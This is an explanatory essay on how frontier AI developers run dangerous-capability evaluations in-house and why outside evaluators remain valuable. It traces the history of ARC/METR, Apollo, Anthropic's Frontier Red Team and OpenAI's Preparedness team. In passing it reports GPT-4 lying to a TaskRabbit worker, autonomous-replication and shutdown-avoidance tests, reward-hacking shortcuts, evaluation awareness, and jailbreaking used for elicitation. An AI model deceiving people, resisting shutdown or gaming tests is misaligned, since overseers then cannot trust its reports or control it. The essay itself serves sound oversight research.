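# In-house evaluation teams at frontier AI developers and the need for outside evaluators

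## What the tests are, and the two gaps outside evaluators could fill

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something that would enable severe harm, such as guide a novice towards a biological weapon, break into well-defended computer systems or act on its own against the people operating it. Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models, run these tests before they release a new model and sometimes while they are still training it. From 2023, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each built an in-house team of its own employees to run them. Over the same years, outside evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research, which no developer owns, tested many of the same companies' models.

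If developers now have capable testers of their own, what remains for outside evaluators to do depends on what was missing to begin with. It could have been the tests themselves, or a reason for anyone outside the company to believe the results.

### From threat to decision

Testing starts from a threat model, an account of how a person, or the AI model itself, could use the model's abilities to cause serious harm. Developers usually consult specialists in the relevant field, such as biology or computer security, when writing these accounts. At OpenAI, a group of company leaders called the Safety Advisory Group then approves them. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) points out that outside experts inform OpenAI's threat models but do not validate the finished versions. If a threat model omits a danger, developers may never test for it, which makes the mistake hard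 to catch later.

Testers can't safely ask a model to help build a real weapon, so they look for warning signs. They work out which abilities would appear before the dangerous one and design harmless tasks that require those earlier abilities. *Declare and Justify* (2024) notes that this method assumes enough time and computing power separate the early ability from the full one for somebody to notice and stop.

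Tests for biological weapons risk show how evaluations become more demanding and more realistic. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, describes the practice of the Forum's members, who are the developers themselves. The simplest test takes a few days and compares the new model's scores on standard sets of biology questions with those of an older model that the developer has already judged safe. If the new model does better, testers check whether it can help novices overcome the main obstacles. For example, if experts believe that most novices are stopped by a lack of laboratory skill, testers check whether the model can supply that skill, using human experts' scores as the yardstick. This can take a couple of weeks. The most demanding test simulates the threat. Novices carry out a harmless stand-in for the dangerous procedure, some with the model and some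 without, and the difference in their success rates measures how much the model helped. Testers also do red teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a system fail or cause harm to find its weaknesses first.

A low score on any of these may only mean that the testers did not try hard enough to draw out the model's best performance, an effort called elicitation. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, lists the usual methods: better prompts, extra training on the kind of task being tested, getting around the model's safeguards, and building software around the model. This software, called the harness, gives the model tools, memory and the chance to retry failed steps.

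The effect can be large. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) cites a cyber test in which the Institute raised the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens, the units of text a model processes. Performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising at the largest budget. OpenAI advises treating a score that is still rising as a lower bound. So two honest teams can test the same model and disagree about how dangerous it is only because one had a better harness or more computing time.

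Experts or automatic graders then turn the model's work into a score, and someone has to check that the score is accurate. When METR tested GPT-5.4, it first estimated that the model could complete tasks that take a person roughly 13 hours. Human reviewers found that some of the successes came from shortcuts that earned credit without doing the work, and the estimate fell to about 6 hours. A score can also be too low if a model recognises that it is being tested, which is called evaluation awareness, and holds back. Apollo tested GPT-5.5 for this by creating a situation where high scores might block the model's release. The model still answered correctly, but its written reasoning showed moderate or stronger signs of evaluation awareness in 52% of samples. OpenAI, which reports both cases, treats the second as both reassuring and a reason for caution, which seems right.

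A score has consequences only when someone compares it with a threshold. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) defines a capability threshold as the level at which access to a model would significantly increase someone's ability to cause severe harm, relative to the tools they already have. Developers publish their thresholds in safety frameworks, which specify the safeguards each threshold requires. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two levels, High and Critical. OpenAI may not release a model that reaches High until safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk. A model that reaches Critical also needs safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it, because a sufficiently capable model can be dangerous even when only the company's own staff are using it.

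The people who run the tests do not usually make the final decision. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence on capabilities and safeguards and makes a recommendation. The company's leadership accepts or rejects it, and a board committee oversees the result. The Frontier Model Forum describes similar separations elsewhere, meant to give technical staff some distance from the pressure to ship. The arrangement is sensible, but everyone involved is still part of the company.

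OpenAI's model Astra went through these last steps in public in 2026. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that, based on internal evaluations and expert assessments, it could not rule out Critical cyber capability. After more testing, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) classified the model at that level on 1 September, meaning that with the right tools it could find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) covered the accompanying restrictions. On 3 September, OpenAI released the model broadly with stronger protections, according to its *Safety overview* (2026).

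In this case, an in-house team found something serious, and OpenAI said so within a day of reaching that conclusion. This is evidence against the view that developers bury whatever their testers find. But an outsider can't learn from one case how often developers find something and keep quiet, and OpenAI itself judged that the new protections were good enough for release.

### Two gaps

A capacity gap exists when nobody runs competent tests for a serious risk, perhaps because nobody has the biologists or the computing budget, or because nobody has thought of the threat. A verification gap exists when someone does run the tests, but only parties with a stake in the result can vouch for them.

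The distinction follows one that Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) make in *Frontier AI Auditing*, where they call for independent audits of AI companies. They argue that internal evaluations fall short because developers have a limited ability to understand and anticipate the risks of what they build, and because their incentives are misaligned, since the company that judges whether a model is safe enough also wants to release it. The first reason corresponds roughly to the capacity gap and the second to the verification gap. But the verification gap would remain even if a developer's staff were scrupulously honest, because people outside the company could not see that they were.

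Brundage and colleagues observe that company statements draw on inside access but lack the credibility of a party without a conflict of interest, while independent assessors often have that credibility but too little access. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) likewise lists freedom from commercial and contractual ties to developers among the distinctive strengths of third-party evaluation.

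An in-house team is a substitute for an outside evaluator to the extent that improving the team makes the outsider's work less valuable, and a complement to the extent that it makes that work more valuable. Some people in the industry have seen in-house teams as substitutes. *AI companies aren't really using external evaluators*, a LessWrong post from the early period of outside testing, paraphrases an unnamed employee of a developer as saying that external evaluators are very slow and that the company is far better at drawing out its models' capabilities. That may well have been true, but it only addresses capacity.

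The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own association, takes the second view in a later report on third-party assessments. It writes that outsiders "complement – but do not replace" internal safety processes, but it does not add that internal teams cannot replace outsiders. The report's list of the purposes outsiders serve is more useful than this statement, because a growing in-house team affects the need for each one differently.

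One function is supplementation, where a developer borrows expertise or staff that it lacks. This adds capacity, so a developer that hires its own biosecurity specialists needs less of it. Another is confirmation, where an outsider repeats the developer's tests, reviews the methods or checks whether the conclusions follow from the evidence. Confirmation depends on in-house work, and more in-house work gives outsiders more to confirm. *Facilitate Internal and Independent Evaluations* (2024), from the American telecommunications agency NTIA, makes the same point, saying that internal assessments could be one of the main things independent evaluators verify, provided developers make them available. The remaining function, which the Forum calls robustness, has outsiders test the model by their own methods. It partly fills both gaps, because a different method can expose a blind spot that a larger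 team using the old method would share, and when the results agree, a reader has more reason to believe both.

### A worked example

A little arithmetic shows how the two gaps interact. The numbers here are illustrative and do not describe any real team.

Let p be the chance, before any testing, that a new model is dangerous. Let d be the chance that the testers detect the danger if it is there, and s the chance that a danger they have detected goes unreported. This last chance includes both outright suppression and cases where managers soften a finding until it no longer reads as a warning. Assume that a safe model always gets a report of "safe".

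A dangerous model can then get the same report in two ways. Either the testers miss the danger, with probability 1 − d, or they find it and the finding does not come out, with probability d·s. The chance that a dangerous model is reported safe is the sum:

q = (1 − d) + d·s

By Bayes' rule, the chance that a model is dangerous after a report of "safe" is

p·q / (p·q + 1 − p)

The numerator is the share of all models that are dangerous and pass anyway; the denominator is the share that pass for any reason.

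Accountants have long thought in these terms. *Measuring Audit Quality*, by Rajgopal, Srinivasan and Zheng, cites DeAngelo's 1981 definition of audit quality as the joint probability that the auditor discovers a breach in the client's accounting system and reports it. In the notation used here, that is d(1 − s), and q is the remaining probability.

With p = 0.2, four kinds of tester compare as follows.

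| Who reports "safe" | d | s | q | Chance of danger after the report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak in-house team | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.600 | 13.0% |
| Strong in-house team | 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.240 | 5.7% |
| Outsider with little access | 0.40 | 0.02 | 0.608 | 13.2% |
| Outsider with full access | 0.95 | 0.02 | 0.069 | 1.7% |

Strengthening the in-house team cuts the remaining risk from 13.0% to 5.7%, but it improves only d and leaves s unchanged. Even if the team never missed a danger, a 4.8% risk would remain. Most of the weak team's false "safe" reports come from dangers it overlooked, while about four fifths of the strong team's come from dangers it found.

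On these numbers, honest reporting, and therefore independence, matters more as testing gets better. Cutting s from 0.2 to 0.02 lowers the risk from 13.0% to 11.3% for the weak team and from 5.7% to 1.7% for the strong team. This is what one would expect if in-house teams can replace outsiders' testing capacity but make outside verification more valuable.

In the third row, an outside tester ten times less likely to withhold a bad result does no better than the weak in-house team, because it finds too little to report. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) traces missed dangers of this kind to shortages of access to the model, information about it, and time. Many outsiders can only send the model queries and read the replies, and Apollo and the AI Security Institute had less than a week with Anthropic's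 Claude Sonnet 4.5. The Institute's list of needs includes a version of the model that does not refuse requests, the ability to switch safeguards off, and regular technical discussions with the developer's testers.

The outsider with little access is more useful as a second opinion than the table suggests. If that outsider and the strong in-house team both report "safe", and their errors are unrelated, the chance of danger is 3.5%, compared with 5.7% when only the team reports. The arrangement in the fourth row is harder to set up, because a company must let an outsider see roughly what its own staff see. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes a trial of something close to it, which began in November 2026 when the company brought in embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company.

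The model leaves out a good deal, including that nobody outside the company knows s. Someone who trusts the developer might estimate s at 0.02, and someone who doesn't might estimate it at 0.5. Given the same strong team and the same published result, the first person should put the chance of danger at 1.7% and the second at 11.6%, a disagreement that more testing by the same team will not resolve.

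An outsider's s is not necessarily low either. The Institute for Law and AI's *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* argues that letting developers pick their own safety auditors creates a conflict of interest. If an evaluator hoping for repeat business reports bad news no more reliably than the in-house team, full access gets it to the same 5.7% as that team, and the company has paid to duplicate what it already had.

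Errors that both sides share are a further problem. When the strong in-house team and the outsider with full access both report "safe", the chance of danger drops to 0.4% if their errors are unrelated. It drops only to 1.3%, not much better than with the outsider alone, if they rely on the same threat model and elicitation methods, so that whatever one misses the other misses too. This is a reason to want outsiders who bring their own methods, and to be somewhat cautious about the developer's guidance on how to test its models, even though that guidance is useful for raising d.

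Treating danger as a yes-or-no property and ruling out false alarms are also simplifications. Real testers can overstate a risk, and Charnock and colleagues expect better access to reduce that error too. Perhaps the most important omission is that s may change once somebody is checking. Brundage and colleagues suggest that developers who expect an independent review may invest in stronger safeguards earlier. Expecting a review could plausibly also make a company more careful about what it leaves out of its reports. If that lowered the strong in-house team's s from 0.2 to 0.05, the chance of danger after that team's own "safe" report would fall from 5.7% to 2.4%, before the outsider ran any tests.

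## 2022 to mid-2023: the first outside tests and the reasons given for independent evaluators

METR began in 2022 as a small project at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit in Berkeley, California. Beth Barnes, who had worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, ran it with a few contractors and interns. In a job advertisement that year, ARC said the project would work out how far existing models were from being able to gain power on their own, and produce measurements that developers could build commitments around. For example, a company might promise that once a model reached a certain level of capability, the company would not train a larger one until it had met a matching standard of alignment, meaning evidence that the model behaves as intended. ARC saw testing companies' models before release as preparation for such commitments. The project became known as ARC Evals. It left ARC and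 took its present name in December 2023, according to METR's *Updates* page.

### The tests of GPT-4 and Claude

ARC Evals tested OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude before their wider release. METR dates the evaluation to 17 March 2023, the earliest entry on its list. In a talk from early that year, *Safety evaluations and standards for AI*, Barnes (2023) said her team was trying to find out whether anyone could get a model, with extra training if necessary, to copy itself to new servers, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. She chose this ability because many of the plausible routes to catastrophe she had considered include a stage where the model spreads and becomes hard to stop.

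OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes how the Alignment Research Center (ARC) tested GPT-4. Because a language model only produces text, ARC wrote a simple program that let GPT-4 run code, write out its reasoning and delegate tasks to copies of itself. ARC asked whether this program could earn money, set up copies of itself and make itself more robust if it ran on a cloud server with a little money and an account with a model provider. The team broke the problem into smaller tasks, such as running a phishing attack on a particular person, installing an open-source language model on a new server, and hiding the program's traces on its current server.

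In the best-known task, GPT-4 messaged a worker on TaskRabbit, a website for hiring people to do odd jobs, to get help with a CAPTCHA, a puzzle used to keep out bots. The worker jokingly asked whether it was a robot. The model reasoned that it should not reveal that it was, and replied that it had a vision impairment. The worker then solved the puzzle. But GPT-4 had human help throughout, as Barnes explained that June in the interview *Crash Testing GPT-4*. ARC had no good way to connect the model to the internet, so a person acted as its web browser and followed its instructions on where to click. Barnes did not think this affected the conclusion much, since she had expected proper browsing tools to arrive soon, and by the time of the interview they had.

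GPT-4 failed at the overall task. When it planned a phishing campaign, it included the necessary steps but took them in the wrong order, sending an email with a link to a website it had not yet built. It still did noticeably better than text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model that Barnes had used as an example in her talk. That model searched a file, found nothing, and then summarized matches that did not exist. It also tended to delete all the files on its own server.

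How much GPT-4's failure proves depends on ARC's access, which was limited in two ways. First, ARC could not fine-tune the model (train it further on examples of the task), so it could not remove the model's trained tendency to refuse some requests or say it couldn't do them. To compensate, ARC's staff sometimes picked the best of several actions the model proposed, and sometimes corrected errors they thought fine-tuning would remove. The model's failure despite this help is more informative than an unaided failure would have been. But the staff had to guess which errors fine-tuning would fix, and Barnes's question had explicitly included fine-tuning.

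Second, ARC tested several early versions of GPT-4 but never the one OpenAI released. The released model could take in more text at once and was better at solving problems, and OpenAI acknowledged that weaknesses of this kind had limited the earlier versions. So ARC's negative result applied to less capable versions than the one the public received.

OpenAI acknowledged both limits in its report, writing that ARC would need to test the final version and do its own fine-tuning before anyone could reliably judge the risk. In the introduction, OpenAI was more confident, concluding that the current model was "probably not yet capable" of replicating autonomously. That was a reasonable guess, but ARC had established only that some earlier versions failed in preliminary experiments.

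It was also unclear what would have happened if GPT-4 had passed. When the interviewer asked Barnes at what point she would tell a company not to release a model, she said ARC was still working this out as it drafted its standards. ARC Evals later wrote a fuller study, *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*. It built four agents from GPT-4 and Claude and gave them twelve tasks, from finding information in a file system to carrying out a complete phishing attack.

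### The founders' reasons

Barnes's main argument was that it should be "someone's job" to look at each new model, work out how it might cause a catastrophe, and decide what the early warnings would be. On this argument, that person could work inside the company, so a developer could have met the need by hiring.

She also said in the talk that several other groups were already evaluating models for dangerous properties. Most were building quick automated tests and studying how scores changed as models grew, she said, and few were spending months probing one model to see whether it was dangerous now. Her own team had no capacity to study models that could help design biological weapons or influence large numbers of users, and she wanted more people to do this work. She was less worried about the expense, arguing that a company that spends hundreds of millions of dollars training a model can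 reasonably spend a few per cent of that on checking whether it is safe.

Barnes also made an argument about competition that is harder to classify. She thought a company might release a dangerous model because its staff wrongly believed it was safe, or because they knew it was risky but expected a rival to do something worse. Better tests would deal with the first problem. For the second, she hoped companies would agree on a specific threshold and on the precautions to take when a model reached it. Such an agreement requires good measurement, so the argument is partly about capacity. But a company that holds back under the agreement also needs to believe its rivals' test results, and it has little reason to take their word for them.

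Barnes named two obstacles to an agreement, the lack of good measurement and the difficulty of trusting auditors. By the second she mostly meant distrust of the evaluators. Her team's tests relied on human judgement, and she worried that an auditor's like or dislike of a company could affect the result. She proposed writing down the procedure in as much detail as possible, but accepted that some trust would always be necessary.

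By June, she wanted companies to pass an evaluation before building a much larger model, as well as before release, since use by their own staff or a few early customers could be almost as risky as a public launch. She also hoped that developers would do more of the work of arguing that their models were below the danger threshold, and that independent evaluators would later check whether the developers' predictions had held up.

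Apollo Research (2023) announced itself in London on 29 May 2023 with the narrower aim of detecting deception, which its founders defined as a model appearing aligned when it is not and concealing this from the people overseeing it. They planned to test models separately for the abilities deception requires, such as having goals and knowing that they are AI models in a particular situation. They also planned to study models' internal workings, since they expected that capable enough models would eventually fool any test based on behaviour alone.

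Apollo Research's reasons were again mostly about missing capacity. Good tests for deception did not exist, and Apollo offered to develop them and help companies find out whether their own models were deceptive. It had eight founding staff and said it mainly lacked engineers and money. In June 2023, the charitable funder Open Philanthropy gave it about $1.5 million (*Apollo Research — Startup Funding*, 2023).

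Some of Apollo's other reasons do depend on independence. The founders promised that if their best tools proved inadequate for auditing dangerous models, they would say so publicly and argue against building or releasing such models, which an employee would find much harder. They were wary of selling audits for profit because of the incentives this would create, and would have preferred charitable or public money. They also wanted to shift the burden of proof to companies, which would have to show that their models were safe, as makers of medicines and aircraft do. Someone other than the company would then have to judge whether it had shown this.

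Apollo also argued that even if it did exactly what ARC Evals did, a second team would be worth having if its mistakes were somewhat unrelated to the first team's. This reason belongs to both categories. A second in-house team would provide only part of this benefit.

None of these texts claims that companies would hide what their testers found. Barnes thought that the people in charge would most likely be mistaken or under pressure. The founders may have believed this, or they may have been tactful because they needed the companies' permission to test anything before release. Their public case was mostly about the capacity to run evaluations, which left it open to challenge once developers began hiring their own evaluators.

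A reader commenting on *Announcing Apollo Research* raised the problem of what happens after an evaluation finds a dangerous capability, which neither more capacity nor more independence would solve. The person who replied agreed that people had neglected the question.

### What the companies and outsiders were asked to do

*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) set out the fullest plan from this period. Its authors included staff of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and ARC, so it is a fair guide to what developers and outside evaluators thought at the time.

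They asked developers to test for dangerous capabilities before and during training as well as before release, and to delay or pause training if the results were worrying enough. Even models meant only for a company's own engineers might need testing before use. They wrote that there is "no substitute for internal model evaluation", because a developer's researchers know how the model was built and have deeper access to it than outsiders. They suggested that the internal evaluators could be independent of the teams building the models and report directly to the company's leaders.

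Shevlane and colleagues proposed two roles for outsiders. External researchers would look for problems in models, and auditors would judge whether a model was safe enough to train or release. Shevlane and colleagues asked developers to give these outsiders access, and asked governments to require audits for highly capable models. The audits would cover the developers' own risk assessments as well as the models.

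One reason Shevlane and colleagues gave for keeping auditors separate concerns trust more than skill. A developer could accidentally or deliberately train a model to pass a known test without making it safer. They compared the deliberate case to the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which cars ran cleanly only when they detected a test. They suggested that developers and auditors keep some tests private. Only tests that the developer has never seen protect against a developer that wants to cheat, and an in-house team cannot provide such tests.

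### Whether anyone inside was doing this work

The companies' own records suggest that they were doing some testing for severe harm in this period, contrary to a common account that outside evaluators started up because nobody inside the companies was doing it. In August 2022, OpenAI began recruiting outside experts, eventually more than 50, to test GPT-4 in fields including biology, chemistry, nuclear risk and cybersecurity. They found that the model could shorten research into unconventional weapons, in some cases by several hours compared with a search engine, but that its answers were often vague or wrong. The cybersecurity experts found it poor at building working attacks. OpenAI also built its own automated tests, mainly for hate speech, advice on self-harm and help with illegal activity.

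Google DeepMind was testing whether models could manipulate people. In one test, a game called "Make-me-say", the model had to get an unsuspecting person to say a particular word. In a CV filed with Congress, Logan Graham says he began leading Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, its in-house team for dangerous capabilities, in November 2022. That was a few months after ARC's project began and half a year before Apollo launched.

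The CV is limited evidence of the team's early work because Graham wrote it later, when the team had grown to 15 researchers, and he gives no dates for the tests it lists. He dates the start of his job to November 2022, but doesn't say how many people worked with him then or what they had tested by the following spring.

Anthropic's *AI Accountability Policy Comment* (2023), sent to the US government in June, is more useful because it describes the situation at the time. Anthropic wrote that people skilled in red teaming worked "almost exclusively" at private AI companies, and that ARC was still developing the standards, tools and expertise it needed for audits. This is nearly the opposite of the common account. Anthropic still asked the government to require external red teaming before release, once good external options existed. It also called testing for dangerous capabilities a new area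 of research, which suggests that its own work was at an early stage too.

The companies had people doing this work in early 2023, but they had not covered every serious risk. OpenAI turned to ARC to test whether GPT-4 could replicate itself, and OpenAI's report describes no comparable in-house test. Outsiders seem to have added the most capacity here. In a later job advertisement, *Generalist Software Engineer, Web Dev and ML focus*, ARC Evals credited its own work with leading people to take for granted that autonomous replication should be tested. Evaluators have an interest in saying this, but the record of the GPT-4 test supports it.

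OpenAI chose the experts who probed GPT-4, decided which versions they and ARC could use, and summarised their findings in its own report. ARC could publish under its own name, but it could not vouch for the model OpenAI released because it had no access to the final version and could not fine-tune the versions it tested.

The outside testers also had ties to the developers. Barnes had worked for two of the three leading developers. Her project's advisers included Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, who is married to Daniela Amodei, a co-founder of Anthropic. There is no sign that these ties affected the results for GPT-4 or Claude, but someone who already doubted the companies could reasonably have asked for a tester with fewer connections to them.

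## 2023 to 2025: how Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind built their own teams

On 21 July 2023, the White House announced that Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers had promised internal and external security testing of their models. The developers could start the internal testing on their own. Over the next two years, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each built up an in-house team to look for catastrophic risks in new models.

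The teams' results fed into the companies' safety frameworks. In a framework, a company tells the public how it intends to respond to worrying test results, which managers could otherwise handle however they liked. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) dates the first of these policies to September 2023. In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies agreed to publish one, and four more joined them later. By December 2025, twelve companies had published theirs. The three developers' early frameworks differed a good deal in how much they constrained the company.

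### Anthropic's Frontier Red Team

Five days after the White House announcement, Anthropic's *Frontier threats red teaming for AI safety* (2023) described a trial project on biological weapons. Over six months, the company had spent more than 150 hours with biosecurity experts testing what information its model could give someone trying to build such a weapon. They began with a threat model, which set out what information is dangerous, how an attacker would have to combine it, and how accurate it would need to be. Building a weapon takes many correct steps in a row, so a single alarming answer is little evidence that the model could help someone complete one.

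The experts then learned to "jailbreak" the model, which means writing prompts that get it to answer requests it would otherwise refuse. They used a private version without the monitoring that Anthropic applies to the public one. Staff turned the experts' knowledge into automated tests to rerun on later models.

The model sometimes gave accurate, detailed answers at an expert's level. This was rare in most, but not all, areas of biology, and larger models did better. Anthropic concluded that a model without safeguards could help an attacker more than the internet alone. It thought the effect was probably small at the time but might become a real danger within two or three years. It also found that changing the training and filtering the model's answers reduced harmful output.

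Anthropic withheld the details because they were too sensitive, and briefed governments and other developers privately. This was reasonable, since a list of the questions a model answers well would help people who want to cause harm. An honest company would have had to do the same, but it left the public with a summary that nobody outside could check. Anthropic seems to have recognized this problem. In the same post, it advertised jobs on its own team and called for new, impartial third parties to carry out national security evaluations.

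The team stayed small. The Wall Street Journal reported that it had 11 people in December 2024. Goldman (2025), in *Inside the Anthropic ‘Red Team’ tasked with breaking its AI models*, put it at about 15 the following September, including a bioengineering expert and three physicists. Anthropic announced that same week that it had raised $13 billion, so money was probably not the constraint. No later headcount is public. Logan Graham led the team from the start and was still leading it in mid-2026.

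By early 2025, the team had a year of results covering four model releases, which Anthropic reported in *Progress from our Frontier Red Team* (2025). The team tested Claude's computer security skills with "capture the flag" exercises, in which a contestant finds and exploits a planted weakness to retrieve a hidden code. In less than a year, Claude went from solving under a quarter of a set of exercises written for high-school competitions to solving nearly all of them. On Cybench, a harder public set, Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved about a third of the problems within five attempts, compared with about 5% for Anthropic's best model a year earlier. The team also wrote new problems to make sure that Claude had not simply seen the answers in its training data.

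A real attack is much harder than a hacking exercise with one planted flaw, because the intruder has to explore a network and move from machine to machine. To test Claude on this harder task, Anthropic worked with researchers at Carnegie Mellon University on simulated networks of around 50 computers. Claude could not get through them by itself, but when the researchers gave it a purpose-built set of software tools, it carried out an attack resembling a known theft of personal data from a credit agency. A team that had tested Claude only without the tools would have reported that it could not carry out such an attack.

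In biology, Claude went from scoring below leading virologists to comfortably above them within a year on a laboratory troubleshooting test designed by the non-profit SecureBio. It also beat human experts on questions about cloning DNA, but remained worse than them at reading scientific figures.

High scores on such questions don't show that a model would help a beginner, so the team ran small controlled trials. Anthropic employees and outside participants wrote plans for acquiring a biological weapon, some with Claude and some with only the internet. One version of the model had been further trained to be less likely to refuse. The groups with Claude seemed to do better, but even the best plan contained mistakes that would have made it fail. Experts who tried the model outside the trials disagreed about how much it had improved. Anthropic concluded that Claude could not reliably guide a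 beginner through the key practical steps, and that its models were getting closer to the threshold for stronger safeguards.

### The delay of Claude 3.7 Sonnet

Anthropic delayed the release of Claude 3.7 Sonnet by ten days because of one of these results. In February 2025, five members of the team were at a conference in California when they learned that a controlled trial suggested the model could help terrorists make biological weapons. They spent hours going through the data in a hotel room but still could not tell whether the model was safe, according to Hvylya, a Ukrainian news site retelling an investigation by TIME.

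Bloomberg Businessweek had told much of the story in May 2025, from the point of view of Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Senior safety staff messaged him days before the planned release, while he was closing an investment round that valued the company at more than $60 billion. Experts from Gryphon Scientific, a biosecurity consultancy, joined the team in the hotel room, and Amodei took part by video. The staff offered to work through the night and finish within 72 hours, which would have kept the release on schedule. Amodei told them to take longer, because they would do the job badly at that pace. After almost a week, they decided the model was less capable than they had feared.

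Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sorts models into AI Safety Levels. A model at level 2 may be able to describe how to build a biological weapon, but not reliably, and not in more detail than a search engine would provide. A model at level 3 could significantly help someone with basic technical training to make or use one. If the team had put Claude 3.7 Sonnet at level 3, Anthropic would have had to add safeguards against theft and misuse. Until those were ready, the policy would have required interim steps, such as weakening the model, blocking some answers or not releasing it.

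The episode is good evidence that an in-house team can act as a check. The warning reached the person who could stop the release, and he gave the testers more time than they had asked for, at an awkward moment for the company. However, the accounts of it come mostly from Anthropic's own staff.

The test results also allowed the release to go ahead, so nobody learned what Anthropic would have done if the safeguards had needed months. The public heard about the alarm only because people at the company later described it to reporters. In a progress report published less than a month after the release, Anthropic describes trials of this kind and argues that the team's work helps the company move "faster, not slower", but does not mention the delay. If Amodei had kept the release on schedule, outsiders would probably never have known that his staff had raised a concern.

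In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, its first model released under level 3. Goldman attributes the decision, which Anthropic called "precautionary and provisional", to the Frontier Red Team's assessments. The company tightened security around the model's weights, the learned numbers someone would need to copy it, and added filters to block help with chemical and nuclear weapons. These safeguards cost money for as long as the model is in use, so they show more commitment than a ten-day wait.

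The team belongs to the policy division under Jack Clark, a co-founder, while Anthropic's other safety teams report to its technical leaders. Its explicit mandate includes publicising what it finds. Graham told Goldman that he knew of no other team with the job of finding these risks as fast as possible and telling the world about them. On its blog, the team has written about entering Claude in hacking competitions, where the model often finished in the top quarter, and about letting it run a small shop in the company's office for about a month.

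This arrangement makes it less likely that bad news stays inside the company, but it can also lead people to suspect that Anthropic exaggerates what its testers find. Jen Weedon, who researches red teaming at Columbia University, told Goldman that the placement probably gives Anthropic leverage in Washington. Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, has accused Amodei of using fear of AI to win rules that would hurt his competitors. Amodei called the accusation "an outrageous lie". Anyone who shares Huang's suspicion has as much reason to want an outside check as people with the more usual worry that a developer will play down its testers' findings.

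Clark defended the team's results by saying that some of its tests have never been published, so nobody can game them. A model can't have memorised the answers to those tests from the internet, but Anthropic has the tests and could still train a model to pass them, a possibility that Shevlane and colleagues raised about developers in 2023.

Herb Lin, a security scholar at Stanford University, said the real test would be whether Anthropic put its business second when its policy team raised a serious concern. He also wondered whether the same leaders would still be at the company in two years.

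### OpenAI's Preparedness team

OpenAI announced its Preparedness team in October 2023, under Aleksander Mądry, a professor on leave from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. OpenAI gave the team four kinds of risk to track: persuasion tailored to individuals; cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; and autonomous replication. It had relied on ARC to test GPT-4 for autonomous replication, but now wanted its own staff to do this testing.

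In his talk *Preparedness @ OpenAI* (2023), Mądry distinguished the Preparedness team's work from that of two others. The Safety Systems team dealt with people misusing OpenAI's current products, and the Superalignment team dealt with future AI systems that might themselves behave badly. Preparedness would study how much harm people could do with AI as it improved. The same month, he told American senators in *Statement of Aleksander Mądry, Head of Preparedness, OpenAI* (2023) that the team would also forecast these risks so that the company could develop safeguards before it needed them.

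The team was small for its brief. Axios' *OpenAI touts ‘scientific approach’ to measure catastrophic risk* (2023) reported in December that it had four members, including Mądry, and that he expected it to grow to between 15 and 20. No later headcount is public.

OpenAI published the first version of its Preparedness Framework on 18 December 2023. The company began the document by admitting that the scientific study of catastrophic risks from AI had "fallen far short of where we need to be" (OpenAI, 2023). It defined a catastrophic risk as one that could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage or kill or severely harm many people.

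The team would score each model as low, medium, high or critical in every category, once without safeguards and once with them. OpenAI could release a model only if it scored medium or below with safeguards, and would stop developing one if it could not bring the risk below critical. A model with high capabilities could therefore still be released if the safeguards reduced its score to medium or below. This made the judgement about safeguards as important as the capability test, and OpenAI was responsible for both.

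Mądry's team could not block a release itself. It sent monthly reports to the Safety Advisory Group, whose members came from across the company, including its product staff. According to *OpenAI Revamps Safety Protocol*, the chief executive, Sam Altman, appointed those members for one-year terms and could override their advice. Bloomberg also reported that the board could reverse his decisions. But a director thinking of overruling Altman would have had in mind that the board had dismissed him only the month before, that he was back within days, and that the company had since replaced most of the board.

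At Mądry's talk, someone in the audience objected that a group made up entirely of OpenAI employees had an obvious selection bias, and asked about outside auditors. Mądry agreed that people with similar experience are prone to groupthink, and said that OpenAI wanted to see more third-party auditors in what was still a young field. He had already given two reasons for audits in the talk: a company might miss something however hard it thought, and it owed the public some accountability. That month he was trying to quadruple the in-house team he led, which could help OpenAI catch more but would not make it accountable to the public.

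OpenAI found one cheap way to get ideas from outside. It ran a competition to identify plausible dangers that its staff might have missed, with a prize of $25,000 in credits for using its models for each of ten winners. Hundreds of people entered. The winning ideas included crashing planes by interfering with their radio systems and tampering with patients' doses of medicine. About 70% of entrants were concerned about AI's powers of persuasion, which OpenAI said it was studying.

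The team's leadership then changed repeatedly. In July 2024, OpenAI moved Mądry to a job on AI reasoning without announcing it publicly, and Joaquin Quiñonero Candela replaced him. By April 2025, Candela had also left the role to become what he called an intern on a healthcare team. A spokesperson said OpenAI had spread the preparedness work across several teams and put safety governance under the Safety Advisory Group, chaired by Sandhini Agarwal. That same month, OpenAI published the second version of its framework. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, welcomed the update but pointed out that the company had quietly dropped a promise to test versions of its models fine-tuned for dangerous fields such as bioengineering.

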